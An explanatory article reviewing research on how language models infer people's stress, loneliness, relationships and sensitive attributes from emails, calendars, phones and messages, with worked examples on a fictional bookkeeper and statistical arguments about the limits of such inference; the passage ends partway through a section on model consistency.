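# Inferring hidden emotional and social states from everyday digital traces with language models

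## Digital traces, explicit facts and hidden states

Everyday records like emails, chats, calendar entries, voice recordings and photos can be evidence of things that nobody recorded, such as whether someone is stressed, lonely or close to a colleague. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to make such inferences for more than a decade. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, have made this much easier because they can read a long private history in its original form.

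A digital trace is a record left by ordinary activity. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) divide the traces on online platforms into content that users create, such as posts and photos, and records of what users do, such as viewing or liking. Their scheme extends in principle to sensors, bank transactions and phone records. People don't produce these traces in response to a researcher's questions, so they aren't trying to please an interviewer. But nobody designed the traces to measure anything, and they may be a poor proxy for what a researcher wants to know. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) call traces "not self-interpreting" in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. What a researcher can infer also depends on whether they have the content of a message or only its metadata, such as its time and length. Metadata can show how evenly two people share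 a conversation, but not whether they are supportive or hostile.

An explicit fact is something that a trace states or nearly states: an appointment, an employer, a home town. A hidden state is a condition of a person that no trace states outright, such as stress, sadness or feeling supported. Researchers also call these latent or private states. The distinction is not always sharp. If someone writes that she is worn out, her words are fairly direct evidence of her state, though she may be joking or making an excuse. Social context means who the people around someone are, how close they are, and how the person experiences those ties. It includes both explicit facts and hidden states, since a contact list may identify someone's sister without showing whether he finds her comforting.

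States change within hours or days, whereas a trait is a lasting disposition, such as anxiousness in general. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, illustrate the difference with two emails from one student, John. In the first he is close to panic over his work, and in the second he is excited about two ideas and wants to discuss them. They write the score of person *u* in context *c* as a sum:

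score(*u*, *c*) = trait(*u*) + state(*u*, *c*) + error(*u*, *c*)

Harry and colleagues analysed 5,001 Reddit posts, three by each of 1,667 users, and attributed about 74% of the variation in personality scores to state and the rest to trait. A language model produced the scores by answering personality questionnaires as if it had written each post. The calculation cannot separate state from error, so the 74% includes both. The researchers also scored every post by two methods, and the two scores for the same dimension had an average correlation of only 0.06. They attribute this to different calibration, but differences in level and spread do not affect a correlation, so error probably makes up a good part of the 74%.

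Asking people directly gives stronger evidence of how they feel. Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach (2022), in *Measuring affect dynamics*, analysed 7,016 users of a smartphone app who had each reported at least 50 times, at random moments, how happy they felt just then. They define a person's trait as the average of those momentary reports, so a single email would provide only one sample of it.

### From word counts to language models

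Early tools such as LIWC and the open-source SEANCE counted words by matching a text against dictionaries of emotional and social vocabulary. SEANCE turns each text into about 250 numbers. Researchers also built features from patterns of activity on social media, and then from passive sensing, in which a phone records data such as movement, sleep or phone use without asking its owner anything. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models and adolescents' donated Instagram messages, reports that sensing studies ran into what some of their practitioners called a "semantic gap" between the behaviour a device logs and the well-being people report. Language models don't need word lists or hand-built features, because they read raw text and can combine remarks scattered across many conversations. Much of the older research used Twitter, largely because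 its posts were easy to obtain. As platforms restricted access, some researchers began asking volunteers to donate their private archives instead.

The newest systems are multimodal language models, which take in images, audio or video along with text. In the basic case described in *Large Language Models* (2026), they output text. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) summarises the usual design, in which a separate network called an encoder converts a picture or a sound into numbers. A small connector then maps those numbers into the space in which the model represents tokens, the words and fragments of words that it works with. After that, the model handles a photo and an email in much the same way. Google's *Gemini models* page lists text, images, video, audio and PDF files as inputs for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, with text as the only output and room for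 about a million tokens at once. That is ample for a week of most people's correspondence. Whatever the input, the model can write about someone's mood as fluently as about the date of her next appointment.

### One week of traces

Ruth is a fictional 36-year-old bookkeeper at a building firm. The table lists five traces from one week of her life.

| Trace | Explicit facts | Plausible readings | What only Ruth could say |
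|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, Tuesday: "Dentist 8:30, Mill Street" | An appointment, with its time and place | A routine check-up, or toothache | Whether she dreaded it |
| Email to her manager Paul, Wednesday 23:40: "Happy to take on the Harlow account too! No problem at all." | She accepted extra work, late in the evening | Enthusiasm, overload, or difficulty in saying no | Whether she was glad, and whether she felt free to refuse |
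| Chat with her friend Dina, Thursday: "So sorry, can't do dinner tonight. Next week?" | She cancelled a dinner and proposed another | Tiredness, too much work, a cooling friendship, or a clash of dates | Whether she was sorry or relieved |
| Voice note to her sister, Friday, 14 seconds, slow and quiet: she will ring on Sunday | She plans to call her sister | Low mood, fatigue, or someone asleep in the next room | How she felt as she spoke |
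| Group photo, Saturday, with the caption "Work summer party": Ruth and four colleagues, all smiling | She was at the party with these people | Friendship, enjoyment, or politeness | Whether she felt that she belonged |

Even an explicit fact like the calendar entry shows only that Ruth planned to go to the dentist, and she may not have gone. A bigger problem is that at least two different stories fit all five traces. In one, Ruth is overloaded, acts cheerful for her manager and is withdrawing from her friends. In the other, she likes working at night, wanted the Harlow account, had double-booked Thursday, and kept her voice down because her flatmate was asleep. The late email is evidence for the first story only to the extent that overloaded people send such emails more often than other people.

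Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remains unestablished. For example, late-night messages show that a person was active at night, but not that anything disturbed their sleep. A kind reply shows that a friend offered support, which the recipient may not have felt. Under this scheme, a report on Ruth could mention the time of her email and name overload as one possible explanation, but would have to add that the records don't establish whether she was overloaded.

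### How researchers score a guess

Studies of such guesses rely mainly on four measures.

- Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the right answer.
- F1 combines precision (of the cases that a model flags, the share that really have the condition) with recall (of the cases that have the condition, the share that the model flags), and it is high only when both are high.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would produce, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.
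- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the people with higher predicted scores are also the people with higher actual scores.

The choice among accuracy, kappa and F1 matters most when one answer is very common. *MOTOR-Bench* (Yuan, Järvenoja and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,440 short clips of Finnish secondary-school students doing science experiments in groups. The emotion label for 65.6% of the clips is "neutral", so a program that answered "neutral" every time would reach 65.6% accuracy without detecting anything. Its kappa would be 0, and its F1, averaged over the four emotion labels, would be about 0.20. Yuan and colleagues therefore use averaged F1 as their main measure.

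If most people score near the middle of a questionnaire's scale, a model that guesses the middle for everyone will be close on average but useless for telling one person from another. For several of their questionnaires, Ding and colleagues found that predicted scores were fairly close to the reported ones, but correlations between the two were near zero or below.

### Three kinds of right answer

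All four measures require a known right answer. Researchers can usually check an explicit fact, for example against a calendar. For a hidden state, they use a self-report, an annotator label or a planted label, and a high score means something different in each case. Whichever they use should come from a source other than the trace itself. Zhao and colleagues warn of circular inference, where a study tests very little because it identifies depressed people by their posts and then predicts depression from the same posts.

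A self-report is a person's own answer to a question about how they feel or what they experienced. No other source shows as directly how an event felt to that person. Ding and colleagues point out that the person's own judgement is part of what is being measured in questions such as whether support felt available.

People can still misreport their feelings, partly because of how memory works. They give too much weight to the last and most intense moments of an experience, and *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* cites findings that they overestimate both good and bad feelings in retrospect. Experience sampling, developed in the early 1970s, reduces this problem by asking people several times a day how they feel at that moment.

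Experience sampling still has other sources of error. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (another name for experience sampling), note that respondents must still understand the question, sum up the relevant information and choose a point on a scale. In a small study of their own, the share of participants who said they had rated the moment they were asked about was 68% with minimal training and 98% with fuller training. People also use different standards of comparison. In one laboratory experiment, groups of volunteers received painful pressure of different average strength but gave the same average ratings, because each person judged the pain against the range they had felt so far. People also typically answer only 70% to 85% of prompts, and the moments they skip may differ from the rest.

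Suppose Ruth's phone had asked her at 23:45 on Wednesday how stressed she was, and she had marked 6 out of 10. She might have been comparing the evening with a terrible month, or rating the whole day. Such errors limit how well any prediction can match self-reports, so some of a model's apparent error may come from the questionnaire. But they give no reason to think that a stranger reading her email would judge her stress more accurately than she did. Momentary ratings are also not always the best self-reports to use. Stone and colleagues note that remembered pain predicts some later behaviour better than the average of momentary ratings does, so the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

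An annotator label is a judgement by an outside reader, human or machine, of what someone else felt or expressed. Such labels are easy to obtain and plentiful, and most large collections of emotional speech and text rely on them. Agreement between annotators shows that a message or a face comes across consistently. In Yuan and colleagues' study, trained educational researchers labelled the classroom clips. On the quarter of the data checked for agreement, kappa was 0.73 for the students' behaviour and 0.70 for whether the students were judging their progress favourably or unfavourably. This is good agreement, but it cannot confirm what the students felt. One of the study's examples is a person who smiles while saying "I really have no idea what I'm thinking."

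Outside annotators' emotion labels can differ considerably from people's own. In staged customer-service conversations, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that agreement between participants' labels and those of three outside annotators was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared self-ratings with outside ratings in a set of spoken monologues whose speakers had rated themselves straight after talking. Concordance, a form of correlation that also penalises differences in level, was about 0.30 for how positive or negative the speaker felt and slightly below zero for how calm or excited. The figures were higher in a second collection, at 0.78 and 0.56, but its speakers were acting and rated themselves only after watching their own recordings, which put them more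 or less in the position of an observer.

An annotator's label is the proper standard for judging how Ruth's email will strike Paul. Using the label to measure how Ruth felt when she sent the email assumes that a reader can identify the writer's private state from the text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as largely unexamined. Replacing the human annotator with a language model does not remove it.

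The third kind of right answer is a planted label, a fact or state written into a made-up person before anyone generates that person's traces. For *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) built 100 such people, each from a simulated life interview of more than 100 questions, and drew 10,088 "hidden facts" about traits, routines, goals and constraints from the interviews. A language model then wrote messages and calendar entries that hint at these facts without naming them. For instance, pharmacy pickups and insurance payments might point to an illness. The method provides an exact answer key without exposing anyone's private life.

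The key is exact, though, partly because of a filter. For each small cluster of facts, a second model received only the four or five fragments meant to convey them and tried to recover the facts. If it failed, or if a fragment gave the answer away, the first model wrote new ones. The process rejected 2,904 fragments and kept 18,261. The test therefore measures how well a model finds states that were deliberately made findable, and it leaves out any state that the second model could not recover. A real bookkeeper can dread the Harlow account, as Ruth does, and send only the cheerful email. If Ruth had been one of the test's made-up people, the first model would have had up to three attempts at writing fragments that revealed her dread to the second, and only fragments that passed would have entered her records.

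## How a language model extracts facts from a phone or an inbox

Researchers tested language models on forum posts before testing them on whole phones. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. In one example, a user mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne because drivers make this turn mainly there. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models, identifying 85.5% of the attributes correctly on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Staab and colleagues estimated that using human readers instead would cost 100 times as much and take 240 times as long.

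The researchers created the labels for this test by reading the profiles and writing down what they could infer. They tested the models only on labels of which they were at least "quite certain". Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from, and they could search the web in difficult cases. No Reddit user confirmed any of the labels. The 85.5% therefore measures how often the models agreed with careful human readers, only on attributes those readers could infer. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, though only 40 labels covered income.

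The researchers gave 311 of their 1,184 attribute labels the lowest of five difficulty ratings, mostly where the text nearly stated the answer. They then ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because regional slang and other indirect cues remained.

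Later studies scored models against other sets of correct answers. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, assigned the same eight attributes to 300 made-up Reddit users and reached the same conclusions with 18 models. They too kept only the labels that a human reader could verify from the comments.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a model the advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, asked it to guess each person's attributes, and checked the guesses against the participants' own questionnaire answers. The model guessed gender correctly for 75% of people, age for 41% (among seven brackets) and income for 9% (among twelve). For income, guessing the most common bracket in the census for everyone would have done just as well. For gender, the more common one in the census made up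 only 36% of the participants, so always guessing the other would have been right for about 64%.

A model can also use attributes like these to identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a model searched the web to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from their anonymised profiles. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications it made were correct.

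### From records to statements

Systems that work on a phone or an inbox follow roughly the same steps. Software gathers the records the owner has let it read, then cleans them, for example by turning coordinates into a street address and dropping unneeded detail. A language model reads the cleaned records and writes statements about the person, often with a reason for each. The same model or another one then compares these statements, revises some and selects which to keep.

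The first pass over Ruth's week might produce "Ruth had a dental appointment on Tuesday", "Ruth has taken on the Harlow account" and "Ruth finds it hard to refuse work". All three are phrased as facts, although her records state only the first two.

The system in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) first extracts facts from a person's messages, then draws conclusions that the messages do not state. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 such conclusions about themselves, drawn from their own chat histories, and gave 77.2% of them four or five out of five for accuracy. Some of the errors came from the extraction step. One participant had pasted a job advertisement into a chat while applying for the job, and the system treated a detail of the advertisement as a fact about the applicant.

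*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attaches a confidence score to every statement it makes about a user. After reading a wedding invitation, it assigns 1.0 to "User is invited to friend's wedding" and 0.4 to the guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. When new records arrive, the system looks up related statements and rewrites them. In one example, an old statement says that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one says that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10. The system merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10, even though the merged statement claims more than either original.

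Eighteen people ran this system on their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues call the confidence scores well calibrated, citing a Brier score of 0.17. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. However, a system that gave every statement 0.76 confidence would have scored about 0.18. Most of the error came from too little confidence, so the confidence scores may still have ranked the statements usefully.

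An inbox also contains many messages its owner did not write or want. One participant reported that the system had presented the subject of a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, as the participant's own interest. Another said the emails in the account were "not representative of my life".

### Priva-See: a test on 465 phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on people's own phones. The researchers built an app, Priva-See, to imitate what an advertising company might do with the permissions that popular apps request. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through a paid research platform, and each installed the app. It collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and ten photos selected as likely to be revealing. Two open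 models, one for text and one for images, drafted statements about the participant from each type of data separately. A second pass then chose the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The process took under three minutes on average.

Participants rated 48.8% of the statements accurate and 16.7% somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the remaining 3.6%.

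Location was the most common topic, at 24.7% of statements, followed by activities (17.6%), finances (17.4%), relationships (11.3%) and employment (9.6%). Medical conditions accounted for 8.5%, religion for 4.5%, politics for 2.4% and sexual orientation for 1.4%. Only 2.6% concerned mental health, or 61 statements across the 465 phones. A statement could count under more than one topic.

Radway and colleagues grouped the inaccuracies by how participants explained them, counting errors in the model's statements together with errors in its reasons for them. Wrong assumptions about income were the most common type, at 33.3%. The model tended to assume that a person earned the average income of the neighbourhood they were in. Low-income participants were heavily over-represented, which probably made this error more common than it would be in a more representative sample.

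Wrong dates or times made up 18.7% of the errors, typically because something that had once been true no longer was. In another 11.9%, the statement was true of someone else. For example, the model wrote that a phone's owner might own or ride a horse, based on a photo of someone beside one, but the person in the photo was the owner's daughter. The model overstated how strongly participants felt about something in 6.4% of the errors, and how close they were to someone in 3.5%.

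The researchers consider their accuracy figures a lower bound, since a large company would have better models and far more data. This is plausible for some of the errors, since a newer model would probably misread fewer acronyms. But a better model given the same records still could not find an income they don't contain.

### Sensitive facts and the records behind them

Many of a model's accurate statements about sensitive matters come from records that contain nearly the same information. Radway and colleagues print 13 examples about mental, medical or reproductive health, with the model's stated reason for each. In 12 of them, the reason refers to a record that includes the name of a condition, a drug, a treatment or a kind of specialist. In the remaining example, the researchers redacted the name of the organisation that the statement was based on. They chose the examples from those that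 participants agreed to share, so 12 out of 13 is not a rate for the whole study. A model's stated reason may also differ from how it arrived at a statement. Still, the pattern is consistent, and some of their examples about money and the law also fit it.

| What the model wrote about the participant | The record that it cited |
|---|---|
| Has ADHD and takes the drug Concerta | A calendar event called "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" |
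| Is in continuing mental health treatment | Repeated calendar entries for counselling and psychiatrist appointments |
| Prioritises mental health and well-being | A history of therapy sessions in the calendar |
| Has, or is close to someone with, rheumatoid arthritis | A contact at an organisation called "Rheumatoid Center" |
| Is probably involved in a court case | A calendar event naming a court and a time |
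| Owes money to an electricity company | A picture of the overdue account |
| Belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | The phone's location, in an area with many members |

Unlike the other statements in the table, the one about the church is based on a base rate, the share of people in the area who belong to it. No record on the phone named the church. In a town where most people are members, such a guess will be right about most residents but wrong about everyone else.

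The mental health statements are mainly about diagnosis and treatment. Extracting them is a serious intrusion, since a participant who let an app read her calendar may not have meant to reveal that she sees a psychiatrist. But an appointment is an explicit fact, and it does not show how she felt that day or whether the treatment is helping. The claim that someone "prioritises" their mental health goes a little further than the therapy sessions it is based on.

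Models can also infer a condition that no text names if it leaves distinctive practical signs. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five recent models acting as personal assistants. Each assistant had a stored memory of a made-up user, with evidence of one sensitive attribute such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. It then answered a routine request, for example about a hotel booking. A second model guessed the attribute from only the request and the reply.

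When instructed to protect privacy, three of the assistants (GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. Yet the second model, which had three guesses, still identified it in 16% to 25% of cases. Huang and colleagues had already subtracted the guesses it also made when the memory held no such evidence. For example, a request for a refrigerator for medicine and a low-sugar breakfast points to diabetes. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. The test also suits conditions like diabetes and pregnancy, which lead people to ask for particular things.

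### What the 48.8% measures

Priva-See drafted many statements and showed each participant the five that looked best, rather than answering a fixed set of questions about everyone. The 48.8% therefore applies only to the selected statements. It doesn't measure how accurate the discarded statements were or how much the system missed about each person. The selection also favoured sensitive statements, which may have been harder to get right than mundane ones.

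Participants judged the statements themselves, which is a strength for facts they know well, such as an employer or a diagnosis, but guards less against vague statements. In the study, 23.9% of the statements were about the "user or someone close to them". In one printed example, the participant or someone close "has a financial or loan-related issue", possibly a mortgage, which must be true of many adults. Showing participants some statements written about other people would have revealed how often a statement is rated well just because it fits almost anyone. The study did not include this comparison, and neither did the studies by Monteiro and colleagues and by Shaikh and colleagues.

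For context, Radway and colleagues cite the average accuracy of major data brokers in identifying people's gender and age group, which is 24.4%. The figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which examined more than 90 ready-made advertising audiences from 19 brokers. The study checked age, gender, and interest in sports, travel and fitness, according to *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

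The two percentages measure different things. The brokers' figure concerns whether people belonged to a particular gender and age group, while Priva-See could skip age and gender and make a statement about someone's insurance policy instead. *Frontier Papers*, a set of notes on marketing research, reports that random selection would have given 26.5%, slightly better than the brokers did. No one has calculated a similar baseline for Priva-See's statements, so the comparison cannot show that Priva-See is twice as good as a broker. The test by Chen and colleagues is closer to a fair comparison because their model had to answer the same questions about every person. The model did much better than chance on age but no better than chance on income.

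### Comfort and permissions

Participants in the Priva-See study tended to be more comfortable with accurate statements than with inaccurate ones, though the correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.263). They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate statements but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Part of this correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything, since the calculation pools five statements from each participant.

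In 65.3% of their explanations for disliking an accurate statement, participants mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private. One person objected to a statement about a connection to addiction recovery because it might expose other people. Participants could welcome errors that flattered them. One whose income the model had overestimated wrote, "I would like to have high income and have people think that." Another participant with an overestimated income worried about how the tax authorities or a burglar might interpret it.

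Monteiro and colleagues likewise found that both right and wrong conclusions could make people uncomfortable. Participants rated 22 of the 215 conclusions as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate and uncomfortable. Average comfort was high, at about four out of five, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion about themselves. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she was disturbed because she had not expected the system to be able to work it out from her earlier chats.

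Seeing the statements also made people less willing to share their data. Radway and colleagues asked participants, before and after they saw the statements, how comfortable they would be granting each permission to a social media app. Comfort fell for all four types of data. In their statistical model, the odds that someone with average ratings would give a higher comfort score fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for calendars, 52% for location and 40% for contacts. People had been reluctant to share their contacts from the start. In a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing data than before.

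The researchers add that comfort fell most among participants who found the statements both accurate and uncomfortable. Their figures support the link with discomfort, but the estimated effects of accuracy for photos, calendars and location are small and could be zero. The estimate for contacts has a margin of error about sixty times narrower than the others, which looks more like a calculation error than real precision.

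The study had no control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing any statements, and participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped to hear concern about privacy. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, and those who declined may have been warier to begin with. Still, the drop in comfort was large and appeared for every type of data, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain all of it. Radway and colleagues recommend that permission requests explain what an app could infer. They did not follow up to see whether any participants changed a setting.

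## Why a trace does not settle the state behind it

A person expresses or hides their emotional or social state and may leave a record, which a reader then interprets to guess the state. Each step can lose information about the state that no later step can restore.

### From the state to the guess

If Ruth was overloaded when she accepted the Harlow account late on Wednesday, she may have chosen cheerful words because her manager Paul would read them. People also write differently when they know software is analysing them. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) describes earlier research in which users stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted their style. An employer that announces it will scan emails for stress may therefore make those emails less informative.

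Even an unguarded reaction often leaves no record. Ruth may have groaned when she read Paul's request, but no device recorded it. Existing records can also contain little information about a person. The 80 adolescents studied by Ding and colleagues had written only 31.6% of the 2.4 million messages in their own archives. For the 13.8% of messages that were photos, calls, reactions and the like, the models received only the type and the time.

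The system that reads the traces also loses information. In the set-up that worked best for Ding and colleagues, software searched a month of messages and passed the model at most 24 excerpts of about 1,300 characters for each questionnaire. A revealing message that the search missed had no effect on the model's guess. The model could also misunderstand an excerpt it received, for instance by taking a joke literally.

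As a result, many states can lead to the same trace. If eagerness, overload and fear of refusing were all equally likely to produce Ruth's email, studying the email more closely could not show which one led Ruth to write it.

### A limit that applies to every reader

Information theory has a general theorem about such chains, the data processing inequality. Let *S* be the state, *T* the trace and *G* the reader's guess. If the guess depends on the state only through the trace, then

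I(*S*; *G*) ≤ I(*S*; *T*)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are unrelated. The inequality means that a guess cannot contain more information about the state than the trace does. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) points out that limits of this kind do not depend on the algorithm, so this one applies equally to a psychologist, a program that counts words and any future language model.

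Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that, when there are two possible answers, the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on a processed version of the data as on the original. A summary of Ruth's week therefore cannot support better guesses than the full records, as long as the reader makes the best possible use of both.

Readers also have background knowledge, *K*, so the limit is I(*S*; *G*) ≤ I(*S*; *T*, *K*). Some of this knowledge is general, such as the fact that bookkeepers are busy before tax deadlines, and helps a reader decide how much weight to give the trace. Some is about Ruth herself, such as her usual working hours, and is in effect another trace. Language models have much general knowledge, which is how GPT-4 could place a forum user in Melbourne from a mention of a hook turn. But that inference worked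 because few other cities have hook turns, whereas people send late emails for many reasons. If the reader asks Ruth how she feels, her answer is new evidence, so the limit set by her records no longer applies.

### Bayes' rule and the late email

Bayes' rule shows how far a clue should change a guess:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The odds before the clue come from the base rate of the condition in the group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the condition is present than when it is absent.

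Suppose that 20% of the staff at Ruth's firm are highly stressed in a given week, and that 40% of highly stressed staff send an email after 23:00 that week, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among 100 staff, 8 of the 20 who are highly stressed send a late email, and so do 16 of the other 80. If Ruth sends one, the probability that she is highly stressed rises from 20% to 8/24, or 33%. In terms of odds, the late email has a likelihood ratio of 40/20 = 2, so it doubles the odds that she is highly stressed from 0.25 to 0.5.

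With these invented but plausible figures, the late email is evidence of stress, but Ruth is probably not highly stressed. On average, learning whether someone sent a late email removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about whether they are highly stressed, measured by mutual information. For a late email to raise the probability to 90%, highly stressed staff would have to send them 36 times as often as other staff.

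The same email can justify different conclusions in different circumstances. If half the staff were highly stressed in the week before an audit, the email would raise the probability that Ruth was highly stressed from 50% to 67%. If she always answered her email at night, stressed or not, the likelihood ratio for her would be 1 and the email would not change that probability.

The calendar entry "Dentist 8:30, Mill Street" is much stronger evidence of an appointment. Suppose Ruth sees a dentist on one working day in 200, puts 80% of those appointments in her calendar, and has a mistaken or outdated dental entry on one in 2,500 of the other days. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.0004 = 2,000, and the entry raises the probability of an appointment from 0.5% to 91%. Dental appointments are far rarer than stress in this example, but the conclusion is much safer because people seldom write such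 an entry for any other reason.

Bayes' rule also shows how little a reader can learn from the absence of a mention. If 10% of highly stressed staff mention stress in a week's emails and 2% of the others do, then finding no mention lowers the probability that someone is highly stressed only from 20% to about 19%. One of the models Ding and colleagues tested treated absence as much stronger evidence, giving a participant a score of 0 for problematic internet use because it found no message that linked social media to anxiety, withdrawal or neglect of other activities. The participant's own answers gave a score of 3.33.

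### Ten late emails with one cause

Suppose that Ruth sends ten late emails in a fortnight. If each email were an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability that she is highly stressed would rise from 20% to 99.6%.

This multiplication is valid only if one late email doesn't make another more likely, both among highly stressed people and among everyone else. But a single cause, such as a client in another time zone, can produce all ten emails. Suppose 40% of highly stressed staff and 20% of other staff are working late hours that fortnight, and everyone working late hours sends about ten late emails. The ten emails then show only that Ruth is working late hours. The likelihood ratio for that is 2, so the probability that she is highly stressed is 33%, the same as after one email. Real cases will usually fall between fully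 independent emails and emails that all share one cause, since some late nights have causes of their own.

Software that keeps updating a profile can build this mistake into its arithmetic. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, present a system that estimates a user's personality, loneliness and mood, among other things, from conversations. Each new numerical observation has a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The system tracks its certainty as a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and updates it with

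new precision = old precision + 1 / (1 − *c*)

If the precision starts at 1, one observation with a confidence of 0.75 raises it to 5, and ten such observations raise it to 41. The margin of error after ten is about a third of what it was after one, even if all ten reflect the same event. The formula also does not account for whether the observations agree, so contradictory ones increase the system's certainty just as much. As safeguards, Lin and colleagues' system gives less weight to attributes with weak support in the conversation and calibrates its final answers against cases with known answers, but neither step checks whether several observations have a common cause.

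### From groups to individuals

Studies often summarise a model's performance across a group as a correlation, which is hard to interpret for one person. One study of voice recordings, for example, found a correlation of 0.37. If predicted and actual scores follow a joint normal distribution, the share of people whom the prediction places in the correct half, above or below average, is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

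A model with a correlation of 0.37 would place 62% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Placing 75% correctly would take a correlation of 0.71, and placing 90% would take 0.95.

Predictions are more dependable when the predicted score is extreme. With the same correlation of 0.37, someone whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average has a 79% chance of really being above average, but only about 2% of people have predicted scores that high.

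Mõttus (2022) makes a similar point in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* by dividing people into thirds. A random guess at whether someone is in the lowest, middle or highest third for job performance is right 33.3% of the time. Knowing which third they are in for conscientiousness improves this by 7.2 percentage points. For health, the improvement is only 1.4 points.

A weak correlation can still help compare groups, because individual errors partly cancel out when they don't all go the same way. An employer might learn that one department is under more strain than another and still have little idea which employees are struggling.

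Acting on individual cases usually requires a yes-or-no decision. A hypothetical program screens 1,000 employees, of whom 10% are highly stressed. It flags 75% of the highly stressed employees (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 75% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Highly stressed | Not highly stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 675 | 700 |
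| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The program flags 300 people and is wrong about 225 of them. It classifies 75% of employees correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 92%. Three false alarms for every correct flag might be acceptable if the only consequence is an optional offer of help, but not if a manager takes flagged people off a project.

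### Noise in the labels

Errors in self-reports and other labels limit the score any model can reach. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variation that reflects real differences rather than error. If the errors are random, the highest correlation any predictor can achieve with the labels is the square root of their reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77.

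Researchers can use the same relationship to correct a result for noisy labels. If the labels behind a correlation of 0.37 had a reliability of 0.6, the model's correlation with the true state would be 0.37/0.77, or about 0.48. The model would then place 66% of people in the correct half instead of 62%. Noisy labels can therefore make a model look worse than it is, but a weak predictor is still weak after the correction.

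The correction also assumes that the errors in the labels are unrelated to the model's errors. That assumption is doubtful when the labels come from annotators who read the same text as the model. Both might mistake Ruth's politeness for enthusiasm, and their agreement would raise the correlation even though neither had identified how she felt.

### Whether a model repeats its own answer

Models also add noise, because the same model can give different answers about the same recording. Krzemińska and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange measured this with 15 anonymised calls to a Polish call centre. They divided the calls into 552 segments and gave the audio and transcripts to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model four times on every segment and analysed 213 measures, from word counts to estimates of emotion.

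The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation for each measure:

ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (*k* − 1) × MS_W)

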